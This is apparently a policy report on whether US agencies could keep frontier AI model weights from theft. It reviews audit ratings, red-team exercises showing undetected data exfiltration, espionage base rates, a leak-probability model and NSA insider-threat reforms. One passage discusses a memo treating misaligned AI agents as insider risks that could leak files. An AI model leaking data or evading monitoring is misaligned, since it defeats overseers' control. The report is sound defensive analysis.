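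These results are hard to compare with earlier ones because OMB changed the questions again in 2025, adding some about governance and about tracking data. It also tested a scoring method that gives double weight to foundations such as governance and complete inventories. Under this method, an agency that averaged 2 on the foundations and 4 on everything else would score 2.7, rather than 3 with equal weighting.

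The Federal Reserve's security rating fell from 4 in 2024 to 3 in 2025 and 2 in 2026, according to *Fed watchdog pushes central bank toward more streamlined IT operations* (Bracken, 2026). The Fed's inspector general attributed part of the decline to a new scoring method that reflects security more accurately but makes high ratings harder to get. The inspector general also found real faults, including divisions that ran their computers independently and policies that the Fed enforced inconsistently.

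However, the inspector general had complained about this decentralised structure several times before, so an overly generous 4 in 2024 is a more likely explanation than a collapse in the Fed's security within two years. New questions probably explain little of the second drop, since Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026) shows that OMB reused the 2025 questions in 2026. Stricter scoring could also lower ratings elsewhere, so the newest reviews are better for finding particular weaknesses than for judging the trend.

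### Recommendations and orders that agencies have not carried out

GAO has made more than 4,400 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010, and as of February 2026 agencies had yet to fully implement over 730 of them. In 2018, about 1,000 of more than 3,000 recommendations were still open. The open share has fallen from about a third to about a sixth, partly because completed recommendations accumulate. But the number still open has also fallen, which suggests some real progress.

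The share of recommendations still open depends heavily on which ones are counted. In May 2024, GAO used a narrower count and found 567 of 1,610 open, or 35 percent. Neither count weights recommendations by importance, so a missing document counts as much as an unprotected database.

The delays matter more for weights than for most government secrets. Across all subjects, agencies have implemented 77 percent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, according to ExecutiveGov. Almost a quarter are therefore still open after five years, and by then any model an agency held when GAO made them would be obsolete.

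Agencies also miss deadlines for direct orders. CISA's security directives are supposed to bind civilian agencies, but more than 75 percent of those agencies missed its deadline for securing their cloud services, according to *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026). The Homeland Security inspector general said CISA had no power to compel agencies to comply.

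The government has also cut CISA's staff, which could leave fewer people to help agencies and follow up on orders. But the missed deadline is poor evidence that the cuts did harm, because CISA would have lacked enforcement power even with a full staff. Measuring the effect of the cuts would require comparing how quickly CISA warned agencies and answered requests for help before and after they were made.

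Other reviews found gaps in work that agencies have to do for themselves:

- OMB told agencies to list their networked devices, such as building controls and laboratory equipment, by September 2024. Two years later, only 15 of 22 large civilian agencies had a list and seven met all the requirements, according to GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026). OPM's failure to list all its servers had made intruders harder to notice.
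- Some agencies did not fully monitor the security of their cloud services, and some had not documented how they would respond to an incident, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), published in June.
- Seventeen of 22 agencies had not fully followed federal guidance in planning for "zero trust", a design in which the network checks every user and device, including those already inside. GAO's *Cybersecurity*, a report from November 2026, said that officials blamed limited staff and money, among other things.

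Zero trust could make weights much harder to steal. At the CIA, it might have stopped Schulte from using the administrator session he had secretly left open. But GAO reviewed the agencies' plans, not how well the finished controls worked, so an agency's most valuable system could be much better or worse protected than you would expect from its plan.

### Do bad ratings predict breaches?

Agencies reported 32,211 security incidents in fiscal year 2023, up from 29,319 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Feds saw more cyberattacks but better detection last year, FISMA report says* (2024). The most notable rise was in "attrition" attacks, which use brute force, such as repeatedly guessing passwords. GAO still gave the 2023 total as its current figure in October 2026.

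This total is almost useless as a count of leaks, because it includes failed attempts and can rise when agencies get better at noticing attacks. GAO also gave a higher figure for 2022 (30,659), which would halve the increase. Only 11 of the incidents in 2023 were "major".

Most agencies with a poor rating in 2022 had no major incident that they knew of the following year. About 34 of the 84 agencies had ineffective programmes in 2022, and even if each major incident the next year had struck a different one of them, at least 23 would have reported none. OPM's auditors reported serious weaknesses from 2007, five years before the first known intrusion. Both comparisons miss thefts that nobody noticed, and badly run agencies are probably the worst at noticing them.

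Poor ratings sometimes come before a breach. Chinese hackers breached the National Institutes of Health in 2024, and auditors had rated the security programme of its parent, the health department, ineffective every year since 2020. But most large agencies have had poor ratings, so many breaches would follow poor ratings even if the ratings didn't predict breaches.

A good audit result is not very reassuring either. Schulte's network at the CIA had passed its certification, though that was not a FISMA rating. The Environmental Protection Agency reached Level 4 in 2025 even though its inspector general found deficiencies in data loss prevention, the tools that spot or block sensitive files leaving a network. An agency holding model weights would need these tools more than almost anything else, but they have little effect on a rating that averages 25 grades.

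The ratings also cover a whole organisation, but a thief needs only one weak system. In September 2026, auditors called the cybersecurity programme at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) "not effective" (Bracken, 2026, *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says*). The IRS is part of the Treasury, and by December lawmakers were questioning financial regulators after a breach of a Treasury system (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). The IRS rating would be evidence about that breach only if the IRS ran the system or had the same weaknesses.

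Auditors check whether controls exist and work at the time of the review. They do not normally establish whether anyone has already copied a file, so the share of agencies rated ineffective does not give a yearly leak rate. The audits are more useful for choosing between custodians, mainly because of their detailed findings on access, monitoring and data leaving the network.

### The agencies most likely to hold weights

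The yearly ratings are least informative about the custodians that matter most for model weights. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) does not apply to national security systems, which include classified networks, though it encourages agencies to use it for those systems. A department could therefore have a good rating for its ordinary systems and poor security on a classified network, or the reverse.

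The defence department, which has agreements with eight AI companies, published part of its 2025 review in July 2026. DoW OIG's *Management Advisory* (2026) warns that the results do not fully represent the department's overall rating. Outsiders therefore cannot use the advisory to judge the networks where the department plans to run frontier models.

There is even less audit evidence on the intelligence agencies. The FBI, which is both an intelligence agency and a police force, is a partial exception. The accounting firm KPMG audited its security for 2025, and the Justice Department's inspector general published material on the audit. The inspector general checked that KPMG had followed auditing standards, but drew no independent conclusion about whether the FBI's controls worked (DOJ OIG, 2026). The FBI's systems would also be a poor guide to the NSA's, since the NSA has a different mission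 and much more technical expertise.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, might receive weights if a developer agreed to provide them. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but auditors normally rate the whole department. Commerce OIG's *Fiscal Year 2026 FISMA Compliance Evaluation* (2026) announced the latest such review in April. In November, GAO listed four open recommendations to Commerce on zero trust, including one to document its progress on its most valuable systems. The open recommendations are a modest warning about the department, but they do not show how the centre stores models or whether it has any weights.

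### The copying of Social Security records

The ratings barely address the danger that the officials in charge may loosen the controls themselves. That danger came up in a 2025 dispute over Social Security records involving staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team first led by Elon Musk.

In August 2025, Chuck Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, filed a whistleblower complaint. He alleged that in June DOGE had put a live copy of the whole country's Social Security information on an unsecured server (Steakin, 2025, *Whistleblower complaint alleges DOGE uploaded all Social Security numbers*). The data came from Numident, a database that includes names, birth dates and parents' names.

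The agency strongly discouraged moving this database into test environments but did not forbid it. According to CPO Magazine's account of the complaint, the agency had rated the request "high risk" because a leak could be catastrophic, and its chief information officer had to approve it. The complaint also alleged that the agency's infrastructure staff could not oversee or audit the new cloud environment, so Borges and others outside DOGE could not see who had access.

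Commissioner Frank Bisignano replied to the Senate in September that the agency had found no evidence that anyone had "accessed, leaked, hacked, or shared" the database without authorisation, according to Washington Examiner's *SSA tells Senate data remains secure after whistleblower allegations tied to DOGE* (2025). This would be reassuring if the agency had kept full records of access to the copy. But if Borges was right that its own staff could not audit the environment, one would expect the agency to find no evidence even if someone had taken the data.

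In January 2026, the Justice Department corrected what it had told a court (Sadoudi (2026), in *DOJ Court Filing Validates Social Security Whistleblower’s Claims*), and the agency said that DOGE team members had accessed and shared sensitive data. PBS journalists wrote that this "seemed to confirm some key concerns" in the complaint (Nawaz and Loffman (2026), in *Whistleblower responds after DOJ confirms DOGE mishandled Social Security data*), which is more careful than the "Validates" in Sadoudi's title. The admission makes Borges more credible, but it does not by itself show that an outsider obtained the cloud copy.

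A second whistleblower made the more serious allegation that a former DOGE worker had claimed to have access to two of the agency's databases and planned to give the data to their next employer, according to *New Social Security whistleblower alleges DOGE worker improperly accessed data* (2026), from Rep. Larson's office. The databases cover more than 500 million living and dead people, TechSpot reported. On March 6, the agency's inspector general told congressional committees that the office was reviewing the complaint, according to NPR's *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* (2026). GAO was already auditing DOGE's access to data at several agencies. The allegation should not count as an established leak, because the whistleblower is anonymous and the former worker's claim of access doesn't prove that they copied the data.

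The move to the cloud, the better-supported part of the case, is still a useful warning. Unlike Snowden or Schulte, the people who wanted the copy did not have to evade the agency's leadership. An official who wants a favoured team to work faster could similarly approve a second copy of a model's weights in a less protected environment. A rule that two people must approve each copy would not help if both answered to that official, and a yearly audit might come months later. A developer with a veto over new copies could refuse, but agencies may well think such a veto conflicts with NSPM-11, which tells them to stop vendors from blocking the use of their systems.

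## What staged attacks on federal networks showed

An audit can confirm that an agency has a security control, but a staged attack tests whether that control stops an intruder. The testers, often called a red team, know when the attack began and exactly what they took, while investigators of real thefts often have to guess. Published tests suggest that a skilled intruder could stay in an ordinary federal network for months, but they provide much less evidence about classified networks.

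### Five months inside a civilian agency

In early 2023, CISA's red team began an exercise against a large civilian agency, imitating hackers working for a foreign government. The law allows CISA to look for weaknesses in federal systems without warning the agency first. A few trusted contacts knew about the exercise, but the agency's security centre did not. CISA published the results in July 2024 without naming the agency.

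The team got in through a web server where the agency had left a known flaw unfixed for three months. The team promptly told its contacts about the flaw, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available fix and did not thoroughly investigate the affected servers. The team could not reach the agency's Windows computers from that server, so it entered those separately after an employee fell for a phishing message. It then took over the whole Windows network and reached several "high-value assets", the government's term for systems whose loss would seriously damage an agency's work. The ones it reached had no noticeable extra protection. From there, the team also got into another civilian agency's network.

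After five months, CISA told the target agency's security centre about the attack, which the centre did not seem to be investigating. CISA's summary describes the team as undetected throughout, but the agency's security software had caught several of the team's tools, including the one in the phishing message. Staff didn't check such alerts every day. System administrators had also spent weeks looking into odd traffic on some servers without telling the security centre. The team watched them and moved its software elsewhere.

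The most worrying result for the security of model weights came by accident, when a bug in one of the team's programs produced 8 gigabytes of continuous network traffic in one afternoon and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual.

CISA spent the next three months working with the agency's staff, who became faster at responding to known methods of attack. The agency removed more than 30 percent of its service accounts, which programs use to log in to other systems. It also rebuilt groups of servers from scratch and began checking for servers that sent unexpected traffic to the internet. These changes address faults the team had exploited, but only another unannounced attack could show whether the agency would now catch an intruder.

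### Taking data out of an Interior Department system

The Interior Department's inspector general tested whether someone already inside a system could send sensitive data out of it, which is a narrower question and closer to the theft of weights. The inspector general's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data Stored* (2024) describes a week of tests on a cloud system that held personal information about tens of thousands of federal employees. The inspector general chose the system because it was a high-value asset, and the department provided a copy with the same security controls so that the tests would not disrupt anyone's work.

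The testers used an ordinary account and installed no special software. They made more than 100 attempts to send out invented personal records that would look real to security tools. The rules let the department end the exercise at once by cutting off the testers' computer, but it never did. Its data loss prevention software blocked none of the attempts, and its security analysts recognised none of them as malicious. More than 30 million invented records, over a gigabyte in total, left the system. For the last attempt, the testers stopped hiding what they were doing and sent a gigabyte to provoke a response, but the department still did not react.

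One defence did work. The testers imitated an infected computer trying dozens of times to contact known malicious servers, and the department or CISA blocked every attempt. The network could therefore block destinations already on a list, but it did not detect sensitive data going somewhere new, which is where a competent thief would send it.

The system had been in the cloud for years, but the department had never run the regular tests of these controls that federal standards require. It accepted nine of the inspector general's ten recommendations in full and the other in part. It promised better detection rules by December 2024. The inspector general said the recommendation on detection rules would count as complete only after a successful retest, which is a stricter standard than accepting a new written policy as proof.

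The test shows that a designated high-value asset can have almost no working protection against data being removed. It is less clear how the same software would have handled weights, because such software looks for patterns like Social Security numbers, which a file of weights does not contain. A custodian of weights would do better to flag any large transfer from the few machines that hold them, but the inspector general did not test for that.

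### Weapon systems and military networks

The military has run many more staged attacks than civilian agencies have published. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (October 2018) reviewed tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons late in development. Nearly all the major programmes tested had flaws that an enemy could have used to make a mission fail.

The testers mostly used simple methods. In one case, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team downloaded 100 gigabytes of data. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". Sometimes the software detected the attack but the operators didn't. One system's warning indicator was always red, so its operators had learned to ignore it. In several tests, the system logged the intrusion, but nobody read the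 logs.

One weapon system was a partial success, satisfactorily keeping out remote attackers but not insiders or people who could get physically near it. The Energy Department's laboratories have a similar record, and we should expect the same pattern from an air-gapped machine that holds weights.

Repairs were often slow. In one test, the programme had fixed only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the remaining ones to take control again. Officials blamed a contractor's error. From 2014 onwards, the Pentagon issued or updated at least 15 policies and guidance documents on the subject, but these do not by themselves repair weapons designed without security in mind.

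Some programme officials told GAO that the tests were unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the NSA replied that the extra information makes up for the testers' limits on time and money, which real attackers do not face. The reply is mostly convincing. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system, while a foreign service could spend years. Many testers also did not need inside information, because they got in with free software and default passwords.

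These results are harder to apply to model weights. Weapons contain specialised computers that are difficult to update, and a classified data centre is easier to patch and monitor than a ship or an aircraft. The testers also often wanted to disrupt the weapon rather than copy files.

### Signs of improvement

A second set of tests at the Interior Department had a much better result. Between May and November 2021, the inspector general ran simulated attacks on all the public-facing systems that the department hosted on its own premises. The department detected the attacks and responded as the two had agreed in advance, so the inspector general closed the evaluation. Nextgov's *Interior's Cyber Threat Detection and Defenses are Sufficient, OIG Finds* (2022) noted that this was an improvement on evaluations in 2015 and 2018.

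The department had also responded quickly to an earlier attack on its wireless networks, which the inspector general called "highly successful". It had dealt with 13 of the recommendations by the time the results came out, according to The Hill's *Interior Department watchdog ‘highly successful’ at hacking agency’s networks*. But it later failed to notice more than 100 attempts to remove data from its cloud system. Most likely, it had improved the defences at the edge of its network, which testers had already attacked, and neglected those that nobody had tested. A good result against outsiders is therefore weak evidence that an agency would notice data leaving.

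The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reported that red teams found military networks harder to breach in fiscal year 2018, but it estimated that defences were not improving faster than the abilities of likely attackers (Edwards (2019), in *DoD’s Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon’s Cybersecurity Posture*). By fiscal year 2022, DOT&E wrote that years of its work had confirmed the assumption that adversaries had already breached the Pentagon's networks. The next year, it found that relatively simple attacks by radio had critically disrupted missions.

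The newest figures are somewhat better. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) judged six of 12 systems survivable, meaning able to keep working under attack, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. The other six fell short mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack. The rise from 30 to 50 percent may be due to chance, because if the true share were still 30 percent, at least six of 12 systems would pass about one time in eight. The rating also covers physical attacks, so it is only a rough measure of computer security.

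Future results may be less informative. In June 2026, GAO said that staff cuts since May 2025 limited how deeply and widely DOT&E could oversee weapon programmes, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). If DOT&E reports fewer failures in the next few years, that may be because it examined less.

### How representative the tests are

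Testers do not choose their targets at random. The Interior Department's cloud system was unusually important, so one would expect it to be better protected than most, which makes the failure more serious. Some other targets volunteer. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), for example, describes a test requested by an infrastructure organisation, and an organisation that asks for a test probably cares more about security than one that doesn't. CISA's unannounced exercise avoids this problem, but it tested only one agency, so it cannot show how many others would have done as badly.

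Published reports probably overrepresent failures to stop staged attacks. The inspector general issued only a short closing memorandum after defences passed a test of public-facing systems, but a full evaluation with ten recommendations after they failed the data-removal test. Similarly, CISA has few lessons to publish when an agency catches a red team in the first week. The detection rate across the government is therefore likely to be higher than these cases suggest, though nobody outside the government can tell by how much.

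Other biases make networks look safer in tests than they would be in a real attack. In *Cyber Assessments*, its summary for fiscal year 2019, DOT&E warned of a widening gap between its red teams and the hackers of foreign states. The summary drew on nearly 40 assessments of commands and military services and more than 60 cybersecurity tests of individual systems. Testers also have to leave some systems alone. GAO described one test in which they were not allowed to attack a contractor's corporate network that the weapon used, and another in which they could not use classified networks to reach their target. An exercise with the same limits would not show whether hackers could reach a classified AI model through the office computers of a company that hosts or updates it.

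None of these teams seems to have used AI tools, and most of the tests took place before AI models became good at hacking. DOT&E wrote in March 2026 that the Pentagon needed sustained investment to imitate threats that use AI. The NSA has run experimental tests of military networks with Mythos, but no results seem to be public. AI would probably change little at an agency like the one CISA attacked, where people got in with known methods. It could matter more on a well-defended network, where an attacker needs undiscovered flaws, though defenders can use the same models to find and fix those flaws first.

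The amounts of data in these tests were also small. The table compares them with the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model.

| Test | Data involved | Share of the model's size | Did the defenders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior Department cloud system | Just over 1 gigabyte sent out in a week | 0.05 percent | No |
| Civilian agency attacked by CISA | 8 gigabytes of accidental traffic in an afternoon | 0.4 percent | No |
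| Weapon system reviewed by GAO | 100 gigabytes downloaded | 5 percent | GAO does not specify |

Monitoring that misses a one-gigabyte transfer might still catch the theft of a two-terabyte model, especially if the thief is in a hurry. But a thief who took 8 gigabytes a day would have the whole model in about eight months, and the agency in CISA's exercise had noticed nothing wrong with that amount of traffic. A custodian would therefore need to limit the total amount of data that leaves over many weeks, as well as watch for sudden large transfers.

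These findings apply to custodians whose machines can reach the internet. No published test had a red team try to carry a large file off an air-gapped government network, as a thief at Los Alamos would have to do. None gave a tester an administrator's job to see whether colleagues noticed the copying, although insiders of that kind took the CIA's and Trenchant's tools. Either test would cost little compared with the value of a frontier model, and a laboratory could run it with a file of random numbers as large as the weights.

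These staged attacks suggest that a serious attempt to breach an ordinary civilian network has a high chance of succeeding. They don't measure how often anyone makes such an attempt, which has to be estimated from the record of real leaks.

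## How often secrets leak, and whether reforms lowered the rate

The best public record for estimating how often secrets leak is a count of American spies, who are only part of the problem.

### Known American spies since 1947

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences up to 2015. Herbig wrote it for the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which the Pentagon set up in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for 20 years. The centre's researchers collected cases from newspapers, biographies and other published accounts. They included people who fled, died or made a plea deal before they could be convicted of espionage, if there was clear evidence against them.

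The table groups the 209 people by when they began, and leaves nine whose clearance status is unknown out of the clearance columns.

| Period in which they began | Known offenders | Held a clearance at the start | Cleared offenders per year | Passed information | Spied for five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51 | 1.5 | 62 | 25 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 50 | 5.0 | 45 | 19 |
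| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37 | 1.4 | 48 | 12 |

Sixty-two of the offenders had no clearance when they began. A third of them worked with an accomplice who had access to secrets, and about a quarter passed only unclassified information, which can still be illegal. Others kept files from an earlier job. Brian Orr, a computer engineer who had worked on the network that controls Air Force satellites, took technical data when he retired and sold it on two thumb drives to an FBI agent posing as a Chinese buyer.

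Volunteers outnumbered recruits by 120 to 87. Among those who began after 1989, foreign intelligence services recruited 16 people, and friends or relatives recruited 11. The files stolen from OPM would help a foreign service find people to recruit, but only about a quarter of the post-1989 cases began with an approach from a foreign service.

Of 155 spies who passed information, 117 spied for at least a year and 56 for five years or more. Long careers fell from 37 percent of the earliest group to 18 percent of the latest, which Herbig called heartening. The real decline is probably smaller, because nobody who began in 2012 could have had a five-year career by 2015, and the most successful recent spies may still be undiscovered. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez, a US government lawyer, in 1983, but the public did not learn of it until 2013. Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, a State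 Department analyst and his wife, spied for Cuba for about 30 years before their arrest in 2009.

Investigators have many more chances to notice a spy who meets a handler and sends reports for years than someone who copies a model's weights once.

### A rate per cleared person

If an average of four million people held clearances between 1990 and 2015 (a round assumption, not an official count), there was about one known new spy a year for every 2.8 million cleared people. The rate would be one in 2.1 million if the average were three million, and one in 3.5 million if it were five million. This uncertainty is small compared with the uncertainty from cases missing from the count of spies.

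The count omits spies who haven't been caught and those whom an agency quietly dismissed. It also requires evidence that a person spied or meant to, so it would exclude someone who hoarded secrets at home, as Harold Martin and Nghia Pho of the NSA did, even if hackers then stole the secrets. It doesn't cover foreign hackers. But it does include people who tried to spy and failed. Of all the people in the count who began after 1989, investigators caught 28 percent before they had passed anything.

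Averaging the leak rate over everyone with a clearance is just as misleading, because many cleared people see few valuable secrets and hardly any could copy a large protected file. Administrators can copy such files, and their rate might be many times higher, but nobody seems to have published a count of spies by the computer privileges they held.

Agencies also ask the Justice Department to investigate suspected leaks, often because they have seen their secrets in the press. A count of these referrals would therefore be a fairly good measure of how often secrets are published, but a very poor measure of how often a foreign government obtains a file and keeps it to itself.

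### Grimes's model of exposed secrets

Another approach starts with the people who share a particular secret. David Robert Grimes, then at the University of Oxford, wanted to show that huge hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, could not have stayed hidden. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumed that each of N people who know a secret has the same small probability, p, of exposing it in any year, whether on purpose or by accident. The expected number of exposures per year is then

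φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the probability that the secret has come out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

To estimate p, he used three secrets that came out, and assumed that the probability of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time each one did. They were PRISM, the NSA programme for collecting internet users' data that Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests.

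| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly probability per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Suppose 1,000 people share a secret for ten years. With the PRISM figure, φ is about 0.0041 and the probability of exposure is 4 percent. With the FBI figure, φ is about 0.22 and the probability is 89 percent. Grimes used the lowest figure throughout, to be as generous as possible to the conspirators. This is reasonable for an argument that large hoaxes fail, but it does not give a realistic estimate for a particular group.

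The original paper also had a mathematical error. When the number of people involved fell over time, because they died or left, the probability of exposure rose and then dropped, even though a secret can't become hidden again once it is out. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed this out within days in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced φt with the integral of φ over time, so that the probability never falls. The results for a constant number of people did not change.

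A different flaw remained because φ is calculated as a probability and so can never exceed one per year. Even a secret shared by the whole world would take three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, measured time in weeks instead, and found that a secret shared by 886,640 drug-company employees would reach 95 percent in 45 weeks, compared with about three years under the yearly formula. For a group of a thousand or fewer, using weeks instead of years makes almost no difference, so this flaw matters little for the staff around a government's copy of a model.

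The choice of data matters much more. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) called the numbers of people involved "complete guesswork". Grimes had counted the whole staff of the NSA, though perhaps only hundreds of them knew about PRISM. If 300 did, the probability per person would be 100 times higher. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) objected that the three cases have little in common, and that nobody can calculate what share of secrets leak without knowing how many never did. The journal's editor fairly replied to the early critics that three estimates were better than none, but estimates that differ by a factor of 60 do not establish a general rate.

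Even a perfect version of the mathematical model would estimate the chance that someone reveals a secret, which is different from the chance that someone steals a file. Anyone who knew about PRISM could have described it to a reporter, whereas stealing weights requires the ability to copy them. The existence of a government's copy may not even be secret, since Los Alamos announced its own in a press release. For weights, N would have to be the number of people who can access the file, which is far smaller than the number who know about it.

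Hagen also noted that Snowden was not the first to disclose the NSA's mass surveillance. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, described the company's cooperation with the agency in 2006, and the NSA employees Thomas Drake and William Binney revealed more, but little changed until Snowden produced documents. Disclosures without proof often do no harm to the people keeping a secret. Leaked model weights are different because a thief can run them without having to convince anyone that they are real.

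The lowest of Grimes's probabilities is about 11 times the rate of known spying per cleared person. His figure covers any exposure of a shared secret, while the spying rate covers only crimes that prosecutors could identify, so the two are compatible. An analyst could make the risk look large or negligible by choosing between them.

### Famous leaks and silent thefts

A leak rate based only on famous cases will be too high, while one based on counts of known spies will be too low. Many studies of leaks feature the NSA and the CIA because their leaks were spectacular. At the average rate of known spying, an agency of 30,000 people would have a new spy about once in 94 years, yet Snowden, Pho and Martin all took secrets from the NSA within a few years of each other. The NSA may well be riskier than the average agency, because its files are more valuable and many of its staff can move data,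 but it would also stand out partly by chance. Custodians that kept their files safe for 50 years are missing from the famous cases because historians have no leak to write about.

The counts are too low because some thefts are never detected. Herbig wrote that there are undoubtedly more American spies whom nobody has uncovered. Nobody knows how many thefts the counts miss, but the gap is probably largest for files that a foreign intelligence service keeps to itself, which is the kind of theft that matters most here.

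There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. Adding more famous cases, or more custodians with no known leaks, would not reveal how many thefts never became known.

Whether a secret was kept for decades can depend on what counts as a leak. During the Second World War, codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England read German military messages, producing intelligence known as Ultra. Thousands of people worked there, but the secret was kept from the Germans, and the British public heard almost nothing about it until 1974. However, John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park, passed decrypted messages to the Soviet Union during the war.

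The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had a similar result. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025, *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*). With Grimes's lowest probability, a secret shared by that many people would have a 71 percent chance of coming out within three years. The public generally did not know about the project until the United States used the bomb, partly because most of the workers did not know what they were building. Klaus Fuchs, who did know, gave the design to the Soviet Union.

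A better example of a secret that held is the early work on public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, invented it in the early 1970s, and the agency did not disclose this until 1997. No theft is publicly known. However, this secret was easier to protect because few people were involved and because American academics independently published the idea in 1976, after which a spy had little to gain by stealing it.

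### Did reforms lower the rate?

The largest recorded fall came before the current reforms, when known spying by people with clearances dropped from five new cases a year in the 1980s to 1.4 a year afterwards. Better vetting may have helped, since the arrests of 1985 led the Pentagon to study its procedures. But the Soviet Union, the intended recipient in about half of the attempts during the 1980s, collapsed in 1991. Unusually many young servicemen had also tried and failed to sell secrets in the 1980s. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the security measures worked.

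The modern reforms began after Chelsea Manning, the Army analyst, gave military reports and diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks. In October 2011, President Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up programmes against insider threats. Minimum standards issued in 2012 called for monitoring what users did on every classified network. Agencies were slow to comply. The CIA's DevLAN still lacked this monitoring in 2016, and the Energy Department had not fully introduced it by 2023. Schulte's theft from DevLAN therefore reflects poorly on how the CIA carried out the order, but it is weak evidence about whether monitoring works.

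Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view in their policy memo, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. They write that the government has successfully addressed the threat from human insiders, and recommend similar monitoring for AI models on classified networks. They are probably right that existing programmes have a gap, since most define an insider as a person, and an AI agent with access to files could also leak them. But they give no evidence that the programmes for human insiders reduced leaks, and the record since 2011 is not good enough to assume they did.

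The NSA went further than most agencies. In June 2013, after Snowden's leak, it began 40 measures called Secure-the-Net. Its director wanted all of them finished by June 2015, and that month the NSA told Congress it had completed 34.

Auditors then checked seven of the measures, chosen because they dealt with the riskiest kinds of access. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) reported the results that August. The published version is heavily blacked out but gives the overall judgement on each measure.

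| Measure | Auditors' judgement |
|---|---|
| Sort administrators into levels with different powers | Effective |
| Count the administrators and remove powers they did not need | Effective |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require a second login check for administrators | Partly done |
| Monitor what privileged users do | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective |
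| Reduce the number of staff allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective |

Some of the failures were basic. Auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, including the large Utah Data Center. Before Snowden's leak, the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access. It had kept the number in a spreadsheet it no longer had, and its list of people allowed to move data had become corrupted in the months before the leak.

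The NSA made many users reapply for their powers, which could have removed unnecessary ones, but the number of users with these powers then rose steadily. For the staff who moved data, officials compared the number of new applications with an earlier estimate they could not support, called the difference a reduction, and recorded the measure as complete. The inspector general found that the agency had sometimes written its internal reports on a measure only after declaring it complete. The NSA's count of completed measures was therefore a poor guide to how well it was protected.

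Three years after Snowden's leak, the NSA's reforms showed the weakest results for the people and powers he had exploited. The NSA called its progress "a good news story", and the inspector general agreed that the measures had reduced some of the risk. The NSA also argued, reasonably, that it had needed to act quickly and that no measure could entirely remove the risk from insiders.

It is less clear how much the NSA improved after that. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported in June 2017 that the agency was "still not fully implementing" the protections, but the auditors had finished their work in July 2016. The findings came out late because the government released the audit only after The New York Times sued for it, as Techdirt's *Oversight Report Shows NSA Failed To Secure Its Systems* noted. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after Snowden's leak, told Tschirhart and Stockton that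 the agency had come to recognise trusted insiders as a real threat. They reported that it now requires two people to approve decisions about sensitive data and monitors staff for unusual behaviour. No later public audit seems to show how consistently it does either.

An assessment of the reforms should date each leak by when the material left the agency, which can be years before the public hears about it.

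| Case | When the material left | Reforms in place at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Snowden, NSA | Summer 2012 to May 2013 | The 2011 order, but none of the NSA's 40 measures |
| Shadow Brokers' tools, NSA | Unknown, but possibly about 2013 | Uncertain |
| Pho, NSA | 2010 to 2015; hackers entered his computer in October 2014 | None at first; the NSA was introducing its measures by the end |
| Martin, NSA | 1996 to 2016 | None at first; most of the NSA's measures by the end |
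| Schulte, CIA | April 2016 | The 2011 order, but no effective monitoring of DevLAN |
| Teixeira, Air National Guard | 2022 to 2023 | The 2011 order and the start of continuous vetting |
| Williams, Trenchant | 2022 to 2025 | Unclear, because the stolen products may not have been classified |

If the tools that the Shadow Brokers leaked left the NSA in about 2013, their leak was not a failure of the measures introduced after Snowden. Martin's case is stronger evidence against those measures, because some of the material in his home dated from 2016. Pho also continued to take files home for up to two years after the NSA began introducing them.

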